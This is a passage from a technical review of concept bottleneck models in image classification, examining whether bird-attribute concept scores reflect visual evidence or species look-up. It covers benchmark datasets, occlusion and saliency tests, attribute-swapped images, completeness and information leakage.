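This saves the annotation work but loses a strength of the original bird labels, which were all visual. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses about 200 generated concepts for the birds and reports as a success that its model linked "a loud, harsh cry" with "a raucous call". The link makes sense, but photographs contain no sound. As with "smelly" in the animal table, scores for such phrases must come from something else, probably the look of birds known to be noisy.

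Park also notes that generated concepts are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect what a particular image shows. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), where two language models describe the images and condense the descriptions into concepts, one of the most influential concepts for the Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which suggests how this can go wrong. Researchers could at least count such errors with the workers' labels, but generated concepts come with no human answers for comparison. Xu and colleagues report only how often these models predicted the right category.

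### Which datasets the papers used

The bird dataset quickly became the default. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, already called it "the standard dataset used to study CBMs", and added synthetic data and a dataset of skin conditions. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined the birds with synthetic data and with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs of everyday things. The table lists eleven works from 2020 to 2026.

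| Work | Year | Concepts for the birds | Other datasets (number of concepts) | Source of the other concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 2020 | 112, class-level | Knee X-rays (10) | Radiologists, for each image |
| *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* | 2022 | The dataset's own labels | CIFAR-100 (170), skin lesions (8) | Separate labelled collections |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 2022 | 112, class-level | CelebA faces (6), three synthetic sets (2 or 3) | Existing image labels; computed |
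| Chauhan and colleagues | 2022 | 112, class-level | Chest X-rays (13), knee X-rays (10) | Radiologists' reports; radiologists |
| *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* | 2023 | Generated list | CIFAR-10 (143), CIFAR-100 (892) | GPT-3 and CLIP |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | 2024 | 112, class-level | CIFAR-10 (143), CIFAR-100 (892), synthetic (100) | GPT-3 and CLIP; computed |
| Xu and colleagues | 2025 | 112; also a generated list | Animals with Attributes 2 (85), chest X-rays (11), several with generated lists | Class-attribute table; radiologists' reports; language models |
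| *Concepts from Representations* | 2026 | Generated list | ImageNet, skin lesions | Language models |
| Galliamov and colleagues | 2026 | Apparently the usual 112 | Animals with Attributes 2 (85), aPascal/aYahoo (64) | Class-attribute table; Mechanical Turk workers |
| Marcou and colleagues | 2026 | 112, also cut to 22 | Animals with Attributes 2 (85, also cut to 9) | Class-attribute table |
| Park | 2026 | 112, class-level | CIFAR-10 (143), CIFAR-100 (892), synthetic (100) | GPT-3 and CLIP; computed |

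The table covers only a selection of works, so the survey by Skirzyński and colleagues is a better guide to how common each dataset is. But the table does show that Animals with Attributes 2 usually serves as a second dataset and aPascal/aYahoo occasionally as a third. None of the listed works uses SUN Attributes.

aPascal/aYahoo should offer variation within each class that the other two datasets lack, because workers labelled its objects one at a time. But the experiment by Galliamov and colleagues most likely used labels averaged over each class, as with the birds. Their models reach a concept accuracy of about 97% on the dataset, yet two workers labelling the same object agreed on only 84% of labels. If workers err independently, that level of agreement means that even a perfect detector would match at most about 91% of one worker's answers.

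### What the bird labels favoured

Methods score better on a benchmark when they suit its labels. The converted bird labels are numerous, binary and almost all visible in a good photograph, and together they determine the species. When Marcou and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier the true concept labels, it identified every bird and every animal correctly. A method designed for incomplete concepts can therefore gain little on the standard test, as the CEM results showed.

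The labels are also strongly correlated, and several methods make use of this. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example that if a user tells the model a yellow warbler's main colour is yellow, the model should also raise its estimate for a yellow crown. Their stochastic CBM does this by learning how concept scores vary together. Xu and colleagues use a graph of related concepts for the same purpose, and Park uses a set of typical concept combinations.

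With class-level labels, however, all of this correlation comes from the species. Let $\bar{c}_{si}$ be the label of species $s$ for concept $i$, as before. For an image $x$, the probability that the labels for concepts $i$ and $j$ are both "present" is

$$P(c_i = 1, c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\bar{c}_{si}\,\bar{c}_{sj}$$

The species determines every attribute label. If a photograph is equally likely to show a crow or a chough, learning that the legs are black reveals the colour of the bill, but only because it reveals the species. The labels therefore contain no correlations within a species. In red-winged blackbirds, for example, brown wings and striped breasts go together because females have both, but in the previous section's made-up example, the vote marked both as absent on every photograph.

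A model could therefore handle the bird correlations perfectly by tracking which species are still possible. This is a sensible way to identify birds, but success at it is weak evidence that the model would learn how symptoms vary together among patients with the same disease, which is closer to what a doctor would need.

The choice of 112 concepts affects explanations too. Park gives the example of a trained model recognising a rose-breasted grosbeak, a black-and-white bird with a red patch on its breast. The strongest evidence was that the belly and breast are not solid in pattern and that the breast is multi-coloured. Park, who knows what the bird looks like, interprets this as a description of the red patch. The explanation could not include red because the conversion left no red concept.

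### Evidence from other kinds of label

Researchers have also used other kinds of data. In the X-ray datasets, radiologists label the concepts, which vary among patients with the same diagnosis. The knee concepts are also graded. Researchers use CelebA to test what happens when concepts are scarce, since six binary concepts have only 64 combinations and cannot distinguish its 256 classes. With synthetic data, researchers know the true concepts exactly and can choose how strongly they depend on each other.

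A method that helps on the birds may not help on other datasets. Xu and colleagues added a concept graph to a CBM and raised its accuracy on the birds from 78.5% to 80.0%, well beyond the variation between runs. On chest X-rays, accuracy went from 66.4% to 66.8%, which could easily be chance. Galliamov and colleagues tested a penalty that limits how much information about the image the concept scores carry. One version improved a joint CBM by 1.8 points on the birds and 6.3 on aPascal/aYahoo, but made it slightly worse on the animals.

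But these datasets are still the exception. Of the seven works in the table published after 2022, only the one by Xu and colleagues uses concept labels that experts provided for individual images. The table's two most recent tests on skin lesions use phrases from language models instead of dermatologists' labels. Disputed concepts have had even less attention. The knee labels mostly come from a single radiologist, so they cannot be used to find where radiologists disagree. SUN Attributes has three votes per label, so it could be used to find where annotators disagree about scenes.

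### The case for a shared benchmark

Researchers have good reasons to keep using the bird dataset. Saralajew and colleagues point out that it has species names, attributes and the locations of body parts, which lets researchers check where in the picture a concept score comes from. The pictures are also easy to understand, so anyone can check whether a model has correctly identified a yellow crown, whereas checking for a bone spur takes a radiologist.

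A shared test also makes it easier to confirm earlier results. Park retrained the main version of the stochastic CBM two years after its release, and the retrained model identified 69.85% of the birds. Vandenhirtz and colleagues had reported 69.87%.

Papers that use the same photographs do not always report comparable numbers. For an ordinary classifier that uses no concepts, Marcou and colleagues report 68.6% accuracy on the birds, Koh and colleagues report 82.5%, and Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9%. These differences probably reflect the choice of network and training, and they are far larger than the one or two points by which new methods typically beat old ones. A small gain is therefore informative only when the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

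Concept scores can differ even more. One common measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would give 50%. For CEMs on the 112 bird concepts, Marcou and colleagues report 97.8% and Xu and colleagues report 61.3%. A gap that wide suggests the two teams used different labels or calculated the measure differently.

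## Concept accuracy and whether it shows that a model sees the concept

The bird models of Koh and colleagues predict about 97% of concept labels correctly. Because all images of a species share the same concept labels, a model can reach this score by recognising the species. The score therefore doesn't show that the models detect features such as black wings and striped breasts in photographs.

### The look-up argument

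The argument has two premises:

1. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels.
2. The test photographs show the same 200 species as the training photographs.

A model can therefore label any test photograph by recognising the species and copying that species' row from the class-attribute table. If it recognises every bird, its concept accuracy is 100%, even if it predicts leg colour without using the legs. A model that detects attributes could also score highly, so the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument, and Bader and colleagues raise the same objection to the original bird test.

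A model can score well this way without recognising every bird. Suppose it recognises a share $p$ of the birds and copies a wrong row for the others, and that the wrong row agrees with the right one on a share $r$ of the labels. Its concept accuracy is then

$$A = p + (1-p)\,r$$

The joint concept bottleneck model (CBM) of Koh and colleagues identified 80.1% of the birds and predicted 96.9% of the concept labels correctly. A model that only identified the species and copied its row of labels would match both figures if its wrong guesses shared an average of 84% of their labels with the right species ($r$ = 84%). That is realistic because networks mostly confuse species that look alike. Even two species picked at random agree on at least 68% of their labels on average, since about four-fifths of all labels are "absent".

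This shows only that look-up could explain the scores. Although no CBM contains an actual table of species, the training photographs labelled "black wing" are exactly the photographs of certain species, so training rewards any feature that identifies those species, wherever it is in the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues found signs of something like look-up in a concept embedding model (CEM). They rounded its concept scores to 0 or 1 and compared the result with the rows for all 200 species. On average, only about 4 of the 112 values differed from the nearest row, although for 30% of photographs that row belonged to the wrong species. So when the CEM is wrong, its scores often nearly match another species' row. Similar species have similar rows, however, which weakens this evidence.

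They also argue that near-perfect concept accuracy is a warning sign. The workers' answers match only about 82% of the species labels, so a model that reported only what each picture shows should score about 82% too. Some of the mismatches are probably workers' mistakes, so a perfect observer might score higher, but it could not reach 100%, because some crows have their legs behind branches and some blackbirds are female.

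The look-up argument doesn't apply to the knee X-rays, because their concept labels vary within a grade.

### What it means for a concept score to be grounded

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the image evidence that a person would use for that concept. For a crow in full view, the evidence for black wings is the colour of the wings. A grounded score for "black wings" would fall if someone repainted the wings white, but would stay the same if they repainted the legs instead.

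*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related property called locality. The paper defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that fully determines whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if nothing outside that region affects the concept's score. For an attribute such as overall size, the region is the whole bird, so most tests focus on attributes of a single body part.

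A score can be grounded but wrong, for example when a model responds to the belly and mistakes buff for white. It can also be right without being grounded, since a score for black legs that comes entirely from the beak could still match the label on every photograph of a crow. This would cause no trouble until an unusual bird appeared, which is when a user would most need to know what the model had detected.

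### Where the concept scores come from

The earliest tests used saliency maps, which give each pixel a number for its influence on a score. In the simplest version, the number for pixel $q$ is the rate at which the score for concept $j$ changes with that pixel:

$$M_q = \left| \frac{\partial g_j(x)}{\partial x_q} \right|$$

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied this method and two refinements of it to joint and independent CBMs, using training photographs on which both models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the legs for "leg colour".

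These results are only examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A saliency map can also look right by accident. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar for one photograph of a sparrow. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the model had used the right evidence.

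Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned such maps into a measurement, using the part locations that workers had marked in the bird dataset. Their test has four steps:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird and resize it to a standard size.
2. Compute a map for one concept, such as "grey forehead", and find its highest point.
3. Draw a square, 90 pixels on each side, around that point.
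4. Count a success if the marked location of the forehead lies inside the square.

They calculated the share of successes for each concept, counting only photographs that have the concept, and averaged these shares over all the concepts.

The table gives the range of results across eight pretrained networks for four kinds of CBM from the previous section and for a new one by Huang and colleagues.

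| Model | Part inside the square | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 11.7–26.2% | 77.2–81.5% |
| Hard CBM | 10.4–28.1% | 76.9–82.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 12.0–32.3% | 77.6–81.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 10.7–46.4% | 77.3–82.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' CBM | 42.4–70.5% | 78.6–83.7% |

If the cropped pictures are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, the square covers about 16% of the picture. A randomly placed square would then contain the part roughly 16% of the time, so standard CBMs did little better than chance, and worse with some networks.

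The comparison with the last row is not quite fair, because the new model produces its own location maps by comparing small regions of the image with learned examples of bird parts, whereas the other models' maps came from a separate saliency method. That method may also work poorly on vision transformers, a newer type of network, and every model in the table scored lowest with this type.

A second experiment avoids the problem by blacking out the relevant part instead of drawing a map. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of their own model, with and without the components meant to improve grounding. Although the two had similar concept accuracy on intact photographs, the version with the extra components lost much more accuracy when the relevant part was blacked out, as expected if it relied on that part.

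### Hiding the relevant part

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which a standard CBM assigned a probability of 86.4% to "grey forehead" for a picture of a bird, and still assigned 82.7% after they removed the head from the picture.

Raman and colleagues measured this effect systematically. They hid the part that a concept describes and recorded how much the concept's score changed, then hid a part belonging to an unrelated concept and recorded the change in the same score. A grounded score should change a lot when the concept's own part is hidden and hardly at all when the unrelated part is hidden.

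| Images | Model | Change with the relevant part hidden | Change with an unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Triangles and squares | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which part was missing. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail blacked out. Filling the hidden area with average colours instead of black gave a similar pattern.

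The CBM did much better on the synthetic images, where each position holds a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others. The model could not infer one shape from another, so it had to use the correct position. Even on these images, Raman and colleagues could reverse its scores almost completely by searching for the most damaging changes to the rest of the image.

The bird results don't support their suggestion that CEMs may help with the problem, which they based partly on CEMs being less affected by such deliberate changes. The CEM's scores changed less when an unrelated part was missing, but also when the relevant part was missing. Saralajew and colleagues found the same in a separate test when they blurred the relevant part. The CEM's concept score fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the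 predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using the blurred areas in a way that its concept scores did not reflect.

One could object that people also infer hidden parts. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow will say its legs are black even if a branch hides them, and species labels train a model to do the same. "White tail" is still the correct label for a white-tailed species after the tail is blacked out. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden parts in the original photographs may have taught their models to make this inference.

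People use a bird's species to fill in what they cannot see, which is a good defence of a model that keeps predicting a white tail when the tail is missing. It does not explain why hiding an unrelated part affects the score as much as hiding the tail does. A birdwatcher looking at a white tail would not become less sure of its colour because something covered the bird's head, since people do not normally let the species override what they can see.

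### Why correlated concepts are hard to separate

A model has little reason to look at the tail if other features already predict the tail's label. Raman and colleagues give a bound for how well this can work. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them are clues to the tail colour. When a clue applies, it is right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and each clue applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images. A model can then predict the tail colour from the clues alone with an error of at most

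$$\varepsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the probability that no clue applies, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that are each 95% reliable and each apply to 30% of images, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The model would be right at least 92% of the time without using the tail.

Species-level labels make this even easier because the species determines every label exactly. A model that can identify the bird from its head and breast already has enough information to predict the label for its tail.

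Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found that high correlation between two concepts increases the risk that a model cannot tell them apart. They got promising first results by weighting some errors more heavily in training. This can help if the training data include exceptions to the correlation, such as white-tailed birds without the usual white breast, because errors on those birds can be given more weight, but it cannot help if two concepts have identical labels on every training image.

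More varied data should also help, since Raman and colleagues found that training on more combinations of concepts made a model's scores more consistent across images with the same label. But the species labels contain at most 200 combinations, one for each species, no matter how many photographs a researcher adds.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

A more direct way to distinguish detection from look-up is to show the model a familiar species with an unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of its usual blue one. A model that detects the crown's colour should predict yellow, while one that recognises the species and looks up its usual crown colour should predict blue.

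Bader and colleagues created 38,400 such pictures for their dataset, SUB, with 50 for each of 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 replacement attributes.

Bader and colleagues made the pictures with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to match a written description. The generator had a similar problem to the models under test, often producing an ordinary blue jay when the description specified a yellow crown. They therefore generated two pictures from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each early step, they averaged the two wherever they were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the blue jay. They gradually stopped averaging as the pictures took shape, and discarded the second one.

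A separate AI model then checked whether each picture showed the new attribute, and Bader and colleagues kept the best 50 of every 500. Finally, human reviewers inspected a sample for each attribute, and the team removed attributes and combinations that often looked wrong. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts, the reviewers judged 98.9% of the remaining labels correct.

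The following table shows the results for those 17 attributes, along with each model's concept accuracy on ordinary photographs, measured against the species labels.

| Who or what labelled the birds | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly left out | Concept accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, species labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
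| CEM, species labels | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM, image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, image labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The two CBMs with about 97% concept accuracy on photographs missed the new attribute in most cases. In almost half the cases, they still predicted the old attribute, which was no longer in the picture. People described the altered birds almost perfectly, although human answers matched only 82.5% of the species labels on ordinary photographs. If concept accuracy on the standard test measured how well someone sees attributes, people should have come last or nearly last on SUB.

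The CEM had the best result, but it may not be representative of other CEMs. Its concept accuracy on photographs was 81.3%, hardly better than always answering "absent", whereas the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on species labels reached 94.9%.

Bader and colleagues note that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. This comparison understates the models' performance, because random guessing would also assign yellow crowns to half of all other birds. The models did better than pure look-up, since a model that recognised every species and copied its row of attributes would never detect the new attribute and would always predict the old one. The CBMs seem to do something between look-up and seeing the attribute, although some of the successes may be birds that the model mistook for a species that does have a yellow crown.

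The models were trained on photographs, so they may fail on SUB because its pictures are artificial. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing species whose generated pictures an ordinary bird classifier could identify without error. But that classifier was not one of the CBMs, which may still have struggled with the artificial pictures. A fairer comparison would test the same CBMs on generated birds with their normal attributes.

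But artificial-looking pictures would not easily explain the errors with old attributes. A model that could not interpret the pictures should predict "present" about as often as usual, roughly a fifth of the time. The CBMs predicted that the missing attribute was present in 46–48% of cases, most likely because they still recognised the species or something close to it.

### How much of the problem comes from species labels

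All these tests rely on altered images or approximate maps. Saralajew and colleagues avoided both by using a network that computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch of the photograph, so they could look up which patch produced a score. They trained the same model once on species labels and once on the workers' image labels, then checked how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. A random location would pass about 7% of the time.

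| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts were based mostly on the head. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the head is especially useful for identifying a species, and the species determines all the other labels. A model that used the head for every concept would also get the head concepts right, so the high figure for those concepts is less impressive than it looks.

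For the model trained on species labels, blurring the head in the photographs lowered the scores of head concepts by an average of 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring the parts that other concepts refer to lowered the scores of those concepts by an average of only 0.135.

Image labels weakened the head's advantage, because they can differ between two birds of the same species. If one photograph shows a brown wing and another a black one, a model can't predict both labels just by recognising the species from its head. The improvement was limited, though. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts that share a description, such as white throat and white belly, and checked whether the patch was nearer to the correct part than to the other. It was nearer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with species labels and 56.9% with image labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

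The better-grounded model had lower concept accuracy, scoring 74.8% on the image labels, while the other model scored 90.4% on the species labels. Always answering "absent" would match about 75% of the image labels, so by this measure the better-grounded model appears to fail completely. A researcher who chose between the two models by concept accuracy would pick the one that relies more on the head.

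Training on image labels did not fix the results on SUB, which suggests that species labels are not the only cause of poor grounding. The CBMs trained on image labels predicted the old attribute less often, but they also detected the new one less often, in 32.8% and 27.1% of cases. They may have learned to predict "absent" more readily, because the workers' labels are noisy and models trained on contradictory labels tend to be less confident. The results therefore do not show how a CBM would perform with accurate image labels.

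Models that never trained on the bird labels have similar trouble. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, which many label-free methods use to score concepts. It compared photographs of the same species with a certain body part visible and hidden. CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was hidden. For birds of another species that lacked the feature, the score was 12.73. CLIP's score thus depended on the species but not on whether the part was visible.

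Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and five similar models on SUB. The models had to choose one option from a list, such as the possible crown colours. They chose the new attribute in 39–47% of cases, far above the 9.3% expected from guessing, so they used some of the visible evidence. But they chose the old attribute in 18–27% of cases, two to three times the rate expected from guessing.

These models learned from captioned pictures of all kinds, in which blue jays nearly always have blue crowns. Accurate image labels for the bird photographs would have the same limitation. They would record every exception in the photographs, as the method of Farhadi and colleagues required to separate wheels from metal, but they could not add a photograph of a blue jay with a yellow crown.

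## Task accuracy and how much of it the annotated attributes explain

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) that identifies three out of four birds shows that its concepts are a good basis for telling species apart only if the attribute labels contain enough information to identify the birds. In Caltech-UCSD Birds, the species-level attribute labels contain enough, but the workers' original answers for the same 112 attributes contain far too little.

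### When a set of concepts is complete

A set of concepts is complete for a task if someone who knows all the concept labels would learn nothing more about the category from the picture. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the category, $X$ the image and $C$ the concept labels. The quantity on the left is the number of bits of information about the category that the image adds to the labels. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure completeness on a scale from 0 to 1:

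$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}$$

The made-up bird table from the start of the report illustrates this. Its attributes were black wings, black legs, a red bill and a red breast. Suppose the task is to distinguish a crow, a chough, an alpine chough and a robin, all equally common, so identifying a bird takes 2 bits. With all four attributes, every bird has its own row and the score is 1. Without "red bill", the chough and the alpine chough have the same row, since both have black wings and red legs, and the labels provide 1.5 bits on average. A clear photograph shows the colour of the bill, so it still provides all 2 bits, and the score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

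The species-level bird labels give each of the 200 species a different row of 112 values. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore describes them as complete by construction, and Havasi and colleagues also give them a score of 1. This is easy to achieve with 112 attributes, since eight well-chosen yes-or-no attributes would be enough to distinguish 200 species.

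The completeness score can reach 1 even when some of the annotated attributes are not visible. When Havasi and colleagues added groups of bird concepts one at a time, completeness reached 1 while further groups were still making the true labels more useful for identifying species. They explain that some labels, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help a classifier that receives them even though the photograph does not show the attribute.

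### How well the workers' answers identify a bird

Saralajew and colleagues tested the image-level labels by training classifiers to predict a bird's species from only a worker's 112 yes-or-no answers about it, without the photograph. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right for 37.5% of the test birds. A linear classifier and a set of decision trees did slightly worse. Keeping only the answers marked "definitely" lowered accuracy to about 25%, because it removed more information than noise.

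A random guess would be right 0.5% of the time, so the workers' answers are informative. But a CBM trained on the same answers identified 58.2% of the birds, and a concept embedding model (CEM) identified 67.5%. Both models must have got more information about the species from the photographs than the answers contain.

The difference between species-level attributes and workers' answers for individual photographs explains why Saralajew and colleagues call the bird dataset incomplete when other researchers call it complete. Each species-level row identifies its species, but the workers' answers vary from one photograph to the next and overlap between species.

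Saralajew and colleagues present 37.5% as a reference point, not a ceiling. One reason is that a yes-or-no answer from one person discards graded evidence. Suppose 70% of people would call the belly of one sparrow species buff, and 40% would say the same of another species. Someone using a single worker's answer to tell the two apart will be right 65% of the time. A model that measures how buff each belly is could score every bird of the first species 0.7 and every bird of the second 0.4, and so separate them perfectly using only the belly.

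Some of the shortfall may also come from a lack of data, since the training set has only about 24 photographs per species.

A model could produce the same scores of 0.7 and 0.4 without using the belly, by recognising each species from its head and learning how often workers tick "buff" for that species. A task accuracy above 37.5% therefore doesn't show whether the model used the belly.

### How a concept score can carry extra information

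"Leakage" is information about the category that reaches the final prediction through the concept layer even though the named concepts do not express it. Most CBMs are "soft", meaning they pass on scores such as 0.9 instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, and the exact score can carry such information.

Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concept labels are useless for the task. But the model could learn to give scores like these (the numbers are made up):

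| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1, 1 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1, 1 |

Concept accuracy is 100%, and the final layer can tell the animals apart by checking which score is higher. Joint training encourages this difference between the scores. With cross-entropy loss, lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.90 adds about 0.05 to the concept error but reduces the category error from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to almost zero. A developer can give the concept error more weight, but the model can then use a smaller difference between the scores.

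Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs when the concept predictor has never been trained on the category. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". A second network used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Because both concepts were false for every remaining image, their true labels would have allowed only guessing, at 50%, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

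The scores were useful because they reflect how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it tends to get a higher "is 4" score, even if both scores are close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is 4" score closely followed the main direction in which the digit images differ. Position along that direction was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

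A model can gain more from leakage when concepts are missing. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive, with concept labels for only two of the numbers. If exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so a classifier given the true labels has to guess in half of all cases. That classifier ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with probability 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its scores for the two labelled numbers also contained information about the third.

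Rounding the scores removes the information in the decimals, but it does not always solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about an image, and the bird bottleneck has 112 yes-or-no concepts.

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard CBMs on the species-level bird labels. Their concept measure is stricter than concept accuracy because a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

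| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted from the image and earlier concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model almost never gets all the concepts right, but it identifies the species correctly more often than any other model in the table. Havasi and colleagues conclude that its concept scores must leak information about the species.

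They prefer the last model, which avoids this kind of leakage and has by far the best concept results. But its two percentages are nearly the same, as we would expect if it recognised the species and then output the attributes listed in that species' row. Predicting each concept with the help of earlier ones makes this easier, because every predicted label narrows down the possible species. A hard bottleneck prevents leakage through decimal values, but it cannot ensure that the model bases its 0s and 1s on the attributes themselves.

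### Measuring leakage against noisy labels

One way to measure leakage is to compare how much a concept's score reveals about the category with how much its true label reveals. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a proposed standard set of tests for concept-based models, adopt such a measure from earlier research. For concept $i$ with score $\hat{C}_i$ and label $C_i$, it is

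$$\text{Leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the number of bits needed to identify the category. Suppose the scores for "fur" in the example above are always 0.95 for cats and 0.90 for dogs, and the two animals are equally common. The label "fur" then provides no information about the animal and the score provides 1 bit, the whole answer, so leakage is 1.

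Alshami and colleagues found that soft scores leak more than hard ones, but that hard models often identify fewer categories correctly. The information in a continuous score is difficult to estimate in practice, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the category depends partly on the concepts and partly on information they leave out. The researchers set the amount of missing information, so they know how much can leak.

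The formula also uses the concept label as the ground truth, but the workers' answers are noisy. In the sparrow example, one worker's answer about the belly provides only about 0.07 bits about the species. The scores of 0.7 and 0.4 provide a full bit, so leakage is 0.93 bits even if the model uses only the belly. With noisy labels, the formula cannot distinguish a model that detects an attribute more consistently than the workers do from one that adds information about the species to its attribute scores.

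### Recovering the species from the concept scores

A person inspecting a concept-based model sees its concept scores. To measure how much of a model's task accuracy these scores can explain, Saralajew and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted two linear probes to predict the species, one from the 112 scores alone and the other from the same scores rounded to 0 or 1.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own task accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
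|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM | Species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With image labels, the CEM's scores account for all but 15 points of its task accuracy. A CEM predicts from a vector for each concept but shows the user only a score, so the missing information should be in the vectors. A linear probe on the vectors identified 68.6% of the birds, which confirmed this and showed that such a probe can match the model when the information is present.

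The gap was smaller with species labels, at 7 points. Those labels identify the species, so the scores contain most of what the model needs.

A CBM's final layer receives only the scores as input, so its smaller gaps need another explanation. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the final layer was trained together with the rest of the CBM, while the probe was trained later, which could account for some or all of the difference.

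The result for the CBM trained on image labels is more puzzling, because its rounded scores identify 52.1% of the birds while the workers' answers, which are also 0s and 1s, identify only 37.5%. Rounding removes the decimals, so they cannot explain the gap. The model may be more consistent than the workers. In the sparrow example, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 round to 1 for every bird of one species and 0 for every bird of the other, which separates the two species more cleanly than the workers' answers do. The probe cannot show whether that consistency comes from the bellies or from recognising the species.

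### Restricting each concept to a small patch

To find out how the information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each score could use. They trained networks on the species labels, mostly without training them to predict the species. In one network, the features behind each score could draw on the whole photograph. In the others, each score came from the single square patch of a 224-pixel-wide photograph that best matched the concept. They then used a probe to test whether the species could be recovered from the scores.

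| Evidence for each concept | Trained to predict | Concept accuracy | Species recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
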